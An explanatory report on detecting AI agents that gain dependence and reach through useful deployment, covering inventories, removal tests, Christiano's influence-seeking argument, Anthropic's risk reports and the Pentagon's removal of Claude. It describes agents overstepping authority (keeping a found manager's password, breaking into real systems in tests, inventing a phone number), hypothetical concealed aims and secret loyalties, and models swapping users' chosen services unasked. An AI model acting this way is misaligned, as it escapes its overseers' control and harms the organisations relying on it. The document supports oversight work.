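# Detecting an AI system that builds strategic position through helpful deployment

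## What it means to gain position by being useful

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks in many steps. It reads files, runs programs, sends messages and places orders, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. Companies, hospitals and governments now give agents work that employees used to do. When an agent does this work well, they give it more, and more work usually requires more access. Over time, an organisation can find it hard to do without the agent, although nobody decided to make it indispensable. This may be harmless, but it looks much the same when something is wrong with the system. The system's overseers have to tell the difference. An overseer is anyone responsible for checking a deployed system, such as the organisation that operates it, its developer, an auditor or a regulator.

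Suppose a hospital brings in an agent to schedule operations. In the first month, the agent reads the surgeons' calendars and proposes a timetable, which a clerk checks. By summer the clerk has stopped checking because the timetable is better than the old one. The agent also knows before anyone else which implants and sterile kits the operations need, so the hospital lets it order them and gives it logins at four suppliers and a spending limit. The clerk retires, and nobody updates the old spreadsheet. After a year, the agent holds the only working record of who has surgery when and what stock each operation needs, and the managers probably wouldn't realize this until they tried to switch it off.

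Strategic position consists of dependence and reach, and both have grown here. Dependence is how much an organisation would lose, and for how long, if it withdrew the system. In this case, it would face cancelled operations and some weeks of rebuilding the record by hand. Reach is the accounts, data, machines, money and people that the system can act on, which now include the supplier logins and the surgeons, who follow the timetable. Together, dependence and reach give the system, or whoever steers it, leverage over others.

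An agent's reach and people's dependence on it can vary separately. An agent that can write to only one calendar may be painful to lose and still have almost no reach, while a trial agent with an administrator's password and no users has plenty of reach but nobody depending on it. Dependence is also affected by substitutability, which is how easily another supplier or method could take over the work. A hospital may find it harder to replace a mediocre agent that holds the only copy of its records than an excellent one whose records anyone can export.

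### Three explanations that look alike from outside

Suppose an auditor visits at the end of that year. By far the most likely explanation for what she finds is that the agent was good at scheduling, so people gave it more to do, much as spreadsheets spread through offices. In that case nothing is wrong with the agent, though the hospital may still have become too dependent on it.

The agent may instead have overstepped its authority to finish a task. For example, when a supplier's website rejects an order, the agent might find a manager's saved password in a shared folder, use it to place the order, and keep the access. There is good evidence that current models do this sort of thing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions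 described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their task recklessly, and it found no attempt at concealment.

In a separate exercise, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both sets of tests ran with the usual cyber safeguards off, so they are a poor guide to how often a scheduling agent would do the same. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control,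 describes a milder example. Researchers on the CRUX project had an agent build and publish an iPhone app, and it made up a phone number instead of asking them for the right one. They found out only afterwards, from the log, the stored record of what the agent did and when.

The remaining explanation is a concealed aim. The aim might be the model's own, produced by training without anyone intending it, or it might belong to someone who tampered with the model. A secret loyalty is a model's concealed tendency to favour a particular person or organisation. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from the research group Forethought, warns that leaders of AI projects could build military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup for those leaders, though it reports no case of this happening. In the hospital example, someone at a vendor could adjust the model to pick one supplier whenever prices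 are close.

Under all three explanations, the auditor sees more tasks, more logins and contented staff at the end of the year. Any differences lie in how the agent got there. If it was popular, somebody approved each extension. If it overstepped, some of its access was never approved, but each piece traces back to a job it had to finish. If it had a concealed aim, it might have taken steps that no job explains. But if the system or the person behind it was careful enough to give every step a plausible reason, the record would look the same as if the agent were popular.

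### Christiano's argument and an objection to it

The best-known case for taking that last possibility seriously is by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in the second half of his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Put as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. Training is a search. Developers try out enormous numbers of variations on a model and keep whatever does well on the training objective.
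2. If progress continues, the search will reach models that understand the world in detail and can adapt their behaviour to reach a goal.
3. At that point a model that seeks influence would also do well in training, because doing well is a good way to get influence. Its score would not separate it from a model that simply does the job.
4. Such models may be common. A great many goals make influence worth having, while the goal that the developers intended is a narrow target.
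5. Once in use, an influence-seeking model gains ground by being useful and looking harmless. If people give more responsibility to whichever systems seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the winning strategy.
6. Society comes to rely on these systems until it could no longer recover if many of them failed together.

The claim that such models may be common is shakier, and Christiano acknowledges that he does not know how often the search would find them. He also gives a reason they might be rare. Training changes a model in small steps, so a model may settle into doing roughly what its developers want well before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. The forecast about capability has held up better. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that, as of early 2026, agents can complete well-scoped software tasks that take human experts over four hours, with that length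 doubling about every seven months.

The step about scores matters most to an overseer, and it holds even if influence-seekers turn out to be rare. If both kinds of model would do good work, the auditor learns very little from a year of good work in the hospital about which kind she is looking at.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) criticizes how researchers gather evidence that AI systems "scheme", or covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. It compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers read a great deal into a few striking episodes, credited the animals with human abilities, and lacked a clear theory to test. The paper finds the same habits in work that describes a model as wanting or plotting something when nobody has ruled out a simpler explanation, such as that the model followed a leading prompt.

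This seems right about a good deal of the evidence. It weakens Christiano's argument less, because that argument concerns what a selection process would favour and applies about as well to a growth-obsessed company as to a mind. Still, an argument that something could happen is not evidence that it has. An overseer can assess dependence and reach without settling this dispute. The hospital can find out what it would lose without the agent, and what the agent can access, before deciding whether the agent wants anything. Motive matters later, when someone has to decide what to do. Narrower permissions may be enough for an agent that oversteps, but they would be a strange response to one that somebody has tampered with.

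### An authorised agent that drifts

Bollinger and colleagues concede that calling an AI system a "threat actor" risks treating it as a person, but say they use the term for the vocabulary it brings. They describe two threat models. In one, a power-seeking agent escapes its developer and gathers money and computing power outside. In the other, "institutional compromise", economic or political pressure leads an institution to give an agent access to powerful systems, which the agent then exploits or mishandles without needing to escape. On their account, the agent is working on the task it was given, and harm arises because the measure it optimises differs from what the institution wants.

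In one invented example, a defence ministry puts an agent in charge of military supplies, with access to inventories, purchasing, transport and budgets. The agent pursues efficiency, reroutes supplies based on its own assessments, and starts making purchases that depart from commanders' intentions. When officials ask about its decisions, it gives justifications that satisfy them. Over six months, the supply chains come to depend on those decisions, and overriding the agent would now disrupt operations. The ministry discovers the weakness during a conflict, when forward positions run short of supplies.

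The agent in this story is popular and gradually exceeds its remit, which is hard to undo because the institution has adapted to it. Bollinger and colleagues found across several strands of their research that, as agents prove useful, operators also review the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to. The clerk who stopped checking the timetable is a small example.

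Bollinger and colleagues argue that existing capabilities are enough for institutional compromise. As a small-scale version, they cite an incident in December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, assigned a routine bug fix, deleted and rebuilt a live system and caused a 13-hour outage. The incident shows what an agent with wide access can do, but it is not a very good match, because everyone notices an outage and the worry about institutional compromise is that nobody would notice anything for months. They call their frameworks exploratory and state that no real incident has yet validated them, because none has been confirmed, so the traces they suggest looking for are still hypotheses.

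### Anthropic's pathways and its change of rating

Developers have begun to publish their own estimates of such risks. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes eight pathways by which a model working inside a powerful organisation could contribute to catastrophe. The model could deliberately do safety research badly in many small ways, or sabotage a few well-chosen experiments. It could plant weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or poison their training data. It could copy itself to outside computers and run there, or run an unauthorised copy inside the company. It could also undermine research at other AI developers, or skew decisions in major governments. The report rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the new model Claude Mythos Preview, still rated the risk very low, but higher than before. The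 August *Risk Report* (2026), which renames the subject "misalignment in high-stakes settings", raised the rating to "low".

Anthropic's February assessment gives the company's limited dependence on Claude at the time as one reason not to worry too much about deliberately poor research. People took part in and reviewed every critical part of the work, so poor work by the model was unlikely to more than quadruple the time a given experiment or safeguard took. Anthropic called this a weak protection and expected it to get weaker as it automated more. It also rated monitoring as weak protection against deliberately poor research, a hidden internal copy and skewed government decisions. For the research and government pathways, Anthropic's case rests mainly on evidence that the model has no inclination to do such things, and Summerfield and colleagues would want to examine that kind of evidence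 closely.

Two accounts of Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" explain it without the discovery of a model with a hidden aim. Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's individual claims as adding up to "very low" and its choice of "low" as a result of having become less certain.

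Mowshowitz still doubts one part of the case, Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would probably catch a misbehaving model. He fairly points out that the company failed to notice its test models had access to the open internet until it went back and searched. The outside review was also limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight.

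### What supply-chain history can and cannot teach

There is no confirmed case of an AI agent gaining position this way, so the closest precedents are people who gained position in software by being helpful or by selling something useful. A product's supply chain is all the outside parties whose code, parts or services go into it. For the hospital's agent, that means the developer of the model, the firm that built the scheduling product around it, the company that hosts it, and probably the volunteers who maintain hundreds of free software packages. A backdoor is a hidden function that gives someone access or control the user has not agreed to. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, which a maintainer accepts or refuses. Strangers usually contribute through pull requests, so they also earn trust that way.

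Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. Under this rule, the hospital's agent should not have been able to reach the manager's password. In October 2024, Anthropic published security plans alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing risk from its models. The plans make access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) temporary and limit it to the smallest necessary set of permissions. They also include an inventory of all software in use, scans of every outside package, and central storage of security logs. Most of this is ordinary good practice against human intruders, and it applies to agents with little change.

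Past human cases are useful because their outcomes are known. Someone using the name Jia Tan did more than two years of helpful work on XZ Utils, a compression tool found across Linux systems, became a maintainer, and in 2024 hid a backdoor in it. We can now study which checks missed the backdoor, which one caught it, and how close it came to succeeding. Nobody can do that yet with a deployed AI agent. Known outcomes can also mislead us a little. Small oddities look like obvious warnings in hindsight, and the record includes only the attempts that somebody found, so we can't tell from it how many went undetected.

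Another difference is that the culprits were people. Bollinger and colleagues note that the usual frameworks for studying attackers assume human motives, speed and limits. When a person does two years of patient work and then plants a backdoor, nobody seriously doubts the intent. The same pattern from an agent would be harder to interpret, since a quirk of training or a clumsy attempt to finish a job might produce it. An agent can also run as thousands of copies with the same flaw, but copying lets overseers put the model through one situation repeatedly, which was impossible with Jia Tan.

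The supply-chain cases usually involve a piece of code or hardware that an investigator can present as proof. Institutional compromise may leave no such evidence. Bollinger and colleagues point out that there is no break-in to find, and perhaps no single incident, and that the institution is both the victim and the operator. Someone has to judge whether the agent's behaviour still serves the institution, and by then that person may rely on figures the agent supplies.

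## Listing what depends on the system and what it can touch

An overseer who doesn't want to rely on the agent's own figures first needs a separate, dated inventory. It records which functions depend on the system and who could take them over. It also records what the system can reach, including accounts and credentials (passwords, keys and other proofs of identity), scheduled jobs, data and spending rights.

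The date matters because an auditor can detect growth only by comparing a list with an earlier one. Without one, an auditor who finds four supplier logins at the end of the year can't tell whether the agent started with four or with none. The table below shows two invented inventories for the hospital's scheduling agent, in the version of the story where it kept a manager's password.

| | 15 January | 15 December | Who approved the change |
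|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Draft timetable, which a clerk checks | Final timetable; orders for implants and sterile kits | The operations manager approved the ordering; nobody approved ending the check |
| Accounts and credentials | Calendar login | Calendar login, four supplier logins, a manager's password | Purchasing approved the supplier logins; nobody approved the password |
| Scheduled jobs | None | Nightly reorder of stock | Purchasing |
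| Data | Surgeons' calendars | Calendars, stock levels, the only current record of what each operation needs | Purchasing approved the stock data; nobody decided that the agent should hold the only record |
| Spending | None | Up to $20,000 a week | Finance director |

The December column alone shows a busy and useful system. Comparing it with the January column lets the auditor ask who agreed to each change, and nobody agreed to three of them. The hospital let the clerk's check lapse and its own spreadsheet go out of date, whereas the agent took the password itself. Only the password gives the agent more access, but the other two changes would make the agent much harder to remove.

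Entries about suppliers go out of date as well. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents and the software that surrounds their models, records two changes in June 2026. SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor, a popular coding tool, for $60 billion. Google stopped serving consumer users of its open-source Gemini CLI in favour of a closed-source successor. An organisation that had listed either tool in May would have needed to review the entry by July.

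### The Financial Stability Board's indicators

Finance has one of the more detailed official schemes for measuring reliance on AI suppliers. It appears in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The scheme starts with an inventory much like the hospital's list, showing where firms use AI by activity, type of AI and importance to the business. It then applies four criteria to outside suppliers.

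A service is critical if its failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet legal obligations. Concentration is the extent to which firms rely on one supplier or a few. Substitutability means the same as in the hospital case. Systemic relevance concerns whether a supplier's failure would hit many firms or the wider financial system. It depends on the other criteria and on how quickly the service could recover.

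| Criterion | Examples of indicators | Data that an authority needs |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Number of critical AI applications from outside suppliers; AI suppliers that appear in firms' recovery plans | Each firm's register of suppliers, its map of critical operations, and its judgment of what is critical |
| Concentration | Number of critical services that rest on one supplier or on closely connected ones; suppliers' market shares | Supplier names from all firms, for models, hardware, cloud computing and data |
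| Substitutability | Cost and time of switching; number of competitive alternatives | Firms' estimates of a switch; public prices and performance rankings |
| Systemic relevance | Number of systemically important firms whose critical operations use outside AI; share of the sector's assets that such firms hold | Criticality data from all those firms, joined to their financial reports |

The data are hard to get. The board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half of the respondents collected monitoring data every year, and none collected it more often. An authority collecting data once a year would have missed every step between the hospital's two lists.

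Firms also apply definitions inconsistently. When they modify an outside company's model, some report it as an outside model and others as their own. Voluntary surveys attract an unrepresentative group of firms, mandatory surveys are more burdensome for everyone, and many AI suppliers fall outside financial regulators' remit.

Criticality is even harder to assess, because an authority has to understand how the AI fits into a firm's operations, and the Financial Stability Board doubts that surveys alone can show this. The few authorities that do measure it rely mostly on firms' own ratings. That seems a weakness, since a firm that has gradually become dependent on an AI system is badly placed to notice it. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which the board cites, outside suppliers had implemented 33% of AI uses in UK finance, up from 17% in 2022. The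 firms rated only about 16% of those outside implementations as highly material. These figures predate much of the recent spread of AI agents, and outsiders can't easily check whether the ratings were right.

The board found little evidence that authorities assess substitutability in any depth. A bank can use public rankings to find another model that performs as well at a similar price, but the rankings don't show how many months the bank would need to move its records and retrain its staff. Those two tasks were the main reasons the hospital's agent was hard to replace.

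### Supplier registers and the Carnegie paper

The European Union has gone further than surveys by requiring financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with suppliers of information and communications technology (ICT). The requirement comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. National authorities had to send the registers to the three European Supervisory Authorities by 30 April 2025, according to *The ESAs announce timeline to collect information* (2024), published by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator and one of the three. The three authorities combined the registers, assessed which suppliers were critical to the financial sector, and published the resulting list on 18 November 2025 (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The list contains 19 companies, according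 to the law firm HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA*.

The benefit comes from combining the registers, because a bank knows its own suppliers but has no way of knowing that hundreds of other banks would need help from the same supplier at the same time if it failed.

The result has gaps. Another law firm, Morgan Lewis, writes in *DORA EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third Party Providers* (2025) that some suppliers missing from the list arguably meet its criteria. A global outage on the day the list was published showed how many companies a working service depends on. Morgan Lewis suggests that supervisors may reach suppliers' suppliers by examining how the designated companies subcontract. A register of contracts can also miss anything a firm obtains without one. The Financial Stability Board points out that firms often use pre-trained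 models with no formal agreement, for example by downloading one. Contracts also don't list permissions, so they won't show an overseer which payments an agent can approve.

Outside finance, it is often unclear whether anyone has made such a list. The advocacy group ARI (2026) argues that the US AI sector lacks both a map of its assets and formal recognition as critical infrastructure. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), examines the energy, transport and communications systems that increasingly rely on AI. It compares the situation to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with.

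Their main recommendation is to apply established practices for making technology resilient, while governments and companies can still change course. They expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people nationwide able to step in when it fails, as the clerk's retirement did at the hospital.

Pendleton and colleagues also stress that AI depends in turn on infrastructure, including data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. An inventory that stops at the agent would miss this. Suppose an electricity company used an agent to help restore power after a blackout, and the agent ran in a data centre on the same grid. The company would lose the agent just when it needed it, unless the data centre's backup supply held out. In a separate article, *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for mapping the systems behind AI and then stress-testing them, so that one failure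 doesn't spread to the rest.

### A worked example of hidden concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. With shares in percent, it ranges from near 0 for a market of many tiny suppliers to 10,000 for a monopoly.

Take an invented region where every hospital buys a scheduling agent from one of three suppliers. Supplier A has 60% of the market, B has 25% and C has 15%:

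60² + 25² + 15² = 3,600 + 625 + 225 = 4,450

Now suppose that A and B both built their products on the same underlying model. For any problem in that model, they count as one supplier with 85%:

85² + 15² = 7,225 + 225 = 7,450

The difference of 3,000 is twice the product of the two shares (2 × 60 × 25), so a hidden link between large suppliers raises the index far more than one between small suppliers. If B and C had shared a model instead, the index would have risen by only 750.

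The right figure depends on what goes wrong. If A goes bankrupt, 60% of the market loses its supplier, B's customers are unaffected, and 4,450 is a fair description. If the shared model has a backdoor, or its developer withdraws it, 85% of the market is affected and the true figure is 7,450. A buyer with a contract from A and a fallback contract from B would wrongly believe it had an alternative. Neither number measures how critical the service is or how long a switch would take, so the board lists those separately. Calculating the higher figure also requires finding out which model each product runs on.

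### Suppliers that coding tools bring in

In the examples so far, somebody signed a contract, but dependence can also begin with a line of code that an AI wrote. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) started from an incident in which one of the researchers asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a bug in a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition package. The model rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, a paid service.

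The researchers then tested seven models with 17,014 prompts across 30 kinds of task. For prompts that asked for new code without naming a provider, they used the Gini index to measure how unevenly each model spread its choices. The index is 0 when a model uses every provider equally often and approaches 1 when it uses only one. The median was 0.80. In the most uneven case, DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google in 98.6% of its speech-recognition programs.

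When the prompt already contained working code for a particular service, the models replaced that service without being asked in 11,582 cases, or 2% of the time. This happened mostly when they were fixing bugs or translating code into another language. A company's agents may make thousands of changes a month, so even a 2% rate could add up to many unrequested swaps. In the study's test with human participants, 87% accepted the code without directly noticing the swap.

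Popularity can't fully explain which services models recommend. Zhang and colleagues compared the models' choices with reported market shares in cloud computing, where Amazon had 32% and Microsoft 23%. The models used Amazon in over 30% of their cloud-hosting programs, in line with its market share, but Microsoft in only 2%. Revenue is only a rough guide to how much public example code a service has, though, and the researchers, who couldn't see the training data, call their comparison a best guess.

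All seven of those models are now old. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, which have also since been superseded, on the narrower question of whether a model favours its own maker's products. It compared ten models from companies with ties to a cloud or software business against three from companies without such ties (DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI). A model's score is how often it picks its maker's services minus how often the three unaffiliated models pick them on the same tasks. This largely removes the effect of popularity, because a service that every model recommends scores zero.

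Six of the ten models leaned significantly toward their makers when they answered a single request. The lean generally grew when they worked as agents and built a project of ten files:

| Model | Single request (percentage points) | Agent (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | +7.9 | +18.2 |

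The study included no Claude models. For OpenAI, it counted Microsoft's services as the company's own because of the partnership between the two.

The result about later files matters more for an inventory. The last four files in each project were for tasks that didn't technically require the first file's supplier, such as translating text in a project about messaging. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first file, it used Google in the later ones about 90% of the time. It might have preferred Google throughout, so Catal and colleagues also gave three of the models a first file that already used a particular supplier. The models largely kept using that supplier in the later files. This tendency was stronger when the supplier was the model's own maker, so the models seem to be influenced both by the existing choice and by a preference for their maker.

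The habit may have an innocent explanation. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested four coding agents on matters of style, such as how to name a field. They made the same default choice in 359 of 360 runs with no existing code, but when existing code did the opposite, they followed it in 359 of 360. A careful programmer would also follow the existing code, because a consistent project is easier to maintain. But this means an agent's first choice of supplier, which may take a second, can determine many later ones.

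None of this shows that a model or its maker intends anything. Catal and colleagues say so of their own results, and they did not measure what any lock-in would cost. But a bias of this size could make deliberate favouritism hard for an overseer to detect. If someone at a vendor did adjust a model to favour one supplier, the effect could look like the ordinary bias that these studies found.

For a small commercial study, *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) collected 2,430 choices by Anthropic's coding agent. They emphasise that the agent goes beyond advice and installs the package, sets up the connection and saves the result to the project. A later, smaller commercial survey of 810 choices, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, found that the newer Claude Fable picks an outside vendor less often than earlier models and writes the feature itself instead. This shortens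 the list of suppliers but may not reduce dependence, because the organisation now relies on code that perhaps only the agent has read closely.

Recommendations also depend on which agent an organisation uses. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents had the same favourite in only seven of 12 categories. Recommendations can change even if the organisation keeps the same agent. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), summarising earlier work, notes that Claude Code's preferred libraries shifted when a release brought in a new model, but not when only the surrounding tool changed. A model update is therefore a good time to redo the inventory.

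Plain instructions help somewhat, so an organisation that cares which supplier it uses should name it. On a test set that Zhang and colleagues deliberately filled with troublesome prompts, the seven models replaced the user's service with another about 30% of the time on average. Telling them to keep the named service cut this to about 10%, but asking them to be fair and objective raised it to about 44%. In the newer study, showing the models a list of alternatives didn't reliably reduce their bias towards particular suppliers.

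### How inventories go wrong

Some agents never get onto the list. An employee can start using one in an afternoon, and if it works through her account, its actions look like hers. In a 2026 survey mentioned in the Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*, 68% of respondents could not clearly tell agents' actions from people's. According to the same article, most large organisations have at least 82 non-human accounts for every human one, although that includes logins for ordinary software. These figures come from an industry body, and there seems to be no official or academic count of what deployed agents have permission to do, so nobody can say with much confidence how large the problem is.

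The inventory includes other agents but omits some of their access. An agent that signs in as a person gets all of that person's access, including any left over from an old job. If the hospital's clerk once worked in payroll and nobody removed her access, an agent using her login could open the salary files, even though the inventory might list it only as a scheduling assistant with calendar access.

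Plugins can similarly widen an agent's reach. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026) describes third-party plugins for Claude Code, which users install from marketplaces they have registered. A plugin may include a connection that gives the agent direct access to databases, issue trackers and other services. It may also include more agents. The main agent can give one of them a task, such as a security review, and gets back only the final result. Plugin makers can restrict which tools these added agents use. An inventory that lists only "coding agent" would omit both the added agents and the connections.

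An organization's contracts may not name every supplier it depends on. The hospital's contract names the firm that sold it the scheduling product, but the model's developer and the hosting company may appear only in that firm's own contracts, which the hospital may not be able to see. The Financial Stability Board calls such companies "nth-party" providers and considers this one of the hardest areas to assess. Many banks, for instance, depend on chip makers only through the cloud companies they rent from. A reseller may also change the underlying model without renaming its product, which would immediately raise the figure in the worked example from 4,450 to 7,450 without changing any contract.

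Finally, an entry can be wrong even when everyone believes it. An inventory copied from the instructions for Anthropic's misconfigured security tests would have wrongly recorded that the models had no internet access. Someone has to try the connection to find out whether it is closed. Entries about dependence need testing too. A manager may write that the hospital could switch back to the clerk's old spreadsheet within a day, but that is a guess until the hospital tries it.

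## Testing whether the system can be removed

Withdrawing a system is the most direct way to measure how much an organisation depends on it. Other evidence, such as the number of functions listed in an inventory or the substitutability indicators that financial authorities collect, is only a proxy.

A short removal test can miss how long the disruption would last. Suppose two hospitals lose their scheduling agents. The first cancels 20 operations a day for two days, and the second cancels four a day for the 30 working days it needs to rebuild its records. The first cancels 40 operations in total and the second cancels 120, but a one-day test would make the first look five times worse off.

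Organisations learn the cost of withdrawal in roughly four ways, and the more realistic ones are also the more expensive.

| Way of finding out | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exit plan on paper | Who should take over each function, and how | Functions that the planners didn't know about; whether the timings are realistic |
| Rehearsed switch to a substitute | Actual time and losses for the functions in the rehearsal | Functions left out; problems that appear only after weeks |
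| Real outage | Losses without warning, with whoever is on shift | The cost of a permanent replacement, since everyone is waiting for the old system to return |
| Forced removal | The whole cost, including approvals, rebuilding and retraining | Losses that nobody measured beforehand; it also comes too late to prevent the dependence |

### Exit plans and rehearsals

Financial regulators already require the two cheaper tests. Under DORA, the EU law behind the supplier registers, a financial firm must have an exit plan for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function, and must test and periodically review the plan. The Bank of England's rules on outsourcing distinguish a planned exit from a "stressed" one, such as after a supplier's insolvency. The difference would matter to the hospital because the vendor would help export the agent's records in a planned exit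 but might have no staff left to help in a stressed one.

People usually write an exit plan from the inventory, so it has the same gaps. The hospital's plan might have a clerk resume scheduling from exported data, even though the clerk has retired and the export leaves out which kit each operation needs.

A rehearsal would expose both problems. Netflix rehearses server failures with a program it built called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down the company's own servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Because failures are routine, the engineers have to build services that survive them. The hospital could run a gentler rehearsal by managing one department's timetable by hand for two weeks. If the pharmacy phones on the second day to ask for its list, the overseer learns that the agent was sending one and can add that to the inventory.

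### The CrowdStrike outage

An accidental outage can test whether a system can be removed. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows so that it can stop attacks. On 19 July 2024, it sent out a faulty update that crashed the computers that received it. Microsoft put the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not restart to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

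Customers recovered from the same faulty file at very different speeds. Most large US airlines were close to normal within a couple of days, while Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at around $500 million. Delta blamed CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike and Microsoft replied that Delta had turned down their help, and Microsoft also pointed to the airline's older systems. Whoever is right, nobody could have predicted from a list of CrowdStrike's customers that Delta would suffer far more damage than its competitors.

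However, the outage is a misleading test of how much companies depended on CrowdStrike. Most could have managed without its protection for a day. They lost money because the software had enough access to take the whole computer down with it, so their losses reflected their dependence on the computers. Similarly, removing an agent in an orderly way might cause little disruption, even if its failure would cause a great deal while it has write access to everything.

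### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

The best-documented case of a large organisation removing an AI model is the US Department of Defense's removal of Anthropic's Claude in 2026. It arose from an open dispute over limits on how the military could use the model, and nobody alleged that Claude had covertly built up its position.

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that a Pentagon security agency gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and that the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon chose Google, OpenAI and xAI in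 the same month (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). It had therefore chosen four suppliers, but until early 2026 Anthropic's Claude was the only model it had authorised for classified work.

In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir, the contractor that hosted Claude for the military, whether the operation had used its model. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said he wondered what would happen if the software refused a request or stopped working during the next raid. He took the worry to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. In a podcast interview covered by Ma (2026) in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, Michael said it was a "whoa moment" for the leadership to find the military so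 dependent on one company with no alternative.

The Pentagon had approved Claude at each stage, but apparently nobody senior had considered the combined effect of the approvals. Senior officials did so only after a supplier asked an awkward question, more than a year after the first approval. Michael also acknowledged that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" while its rivals were slower to send engineers to work alongside the customer. This is an ordinary way for a company to gain position by being helpful.

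By then, the Pentagon and Anthropic were already arguing about contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare and argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon's public position was that no vendor may "insert itself into the chain of command", O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the two restrictions covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

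On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that the company was dangerous, and the second that it was essential. The California court later held this inconsistency against the government, but it is roughly what one would expect from a customer that rejects a supplier's terms and can't easily do without the product.

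Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave those that relied on them, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase them out. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. A few days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days.

### The removal

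Officials started listing what depended on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, only after the order to remove it. The Pentagon told contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic, and the health department told its staff to find out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. Lockheed Martin, an arms manufacturer, expected little disruption because no part of its work depended on a single model supplier.

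Many users didn't want to give Claude up. In March, Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors for a story carried by Air Force Times. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. Developers didn't want to lose agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data. One official said colleagues had gone back to Excel for queries that Claude had handled. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to delay, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline.

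A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple. However, Palantir would also have to rebuild parts of its software, because Maven, its platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, used prompts and workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's coding tool. Every replacement also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Another contractor expected recertification to take months.

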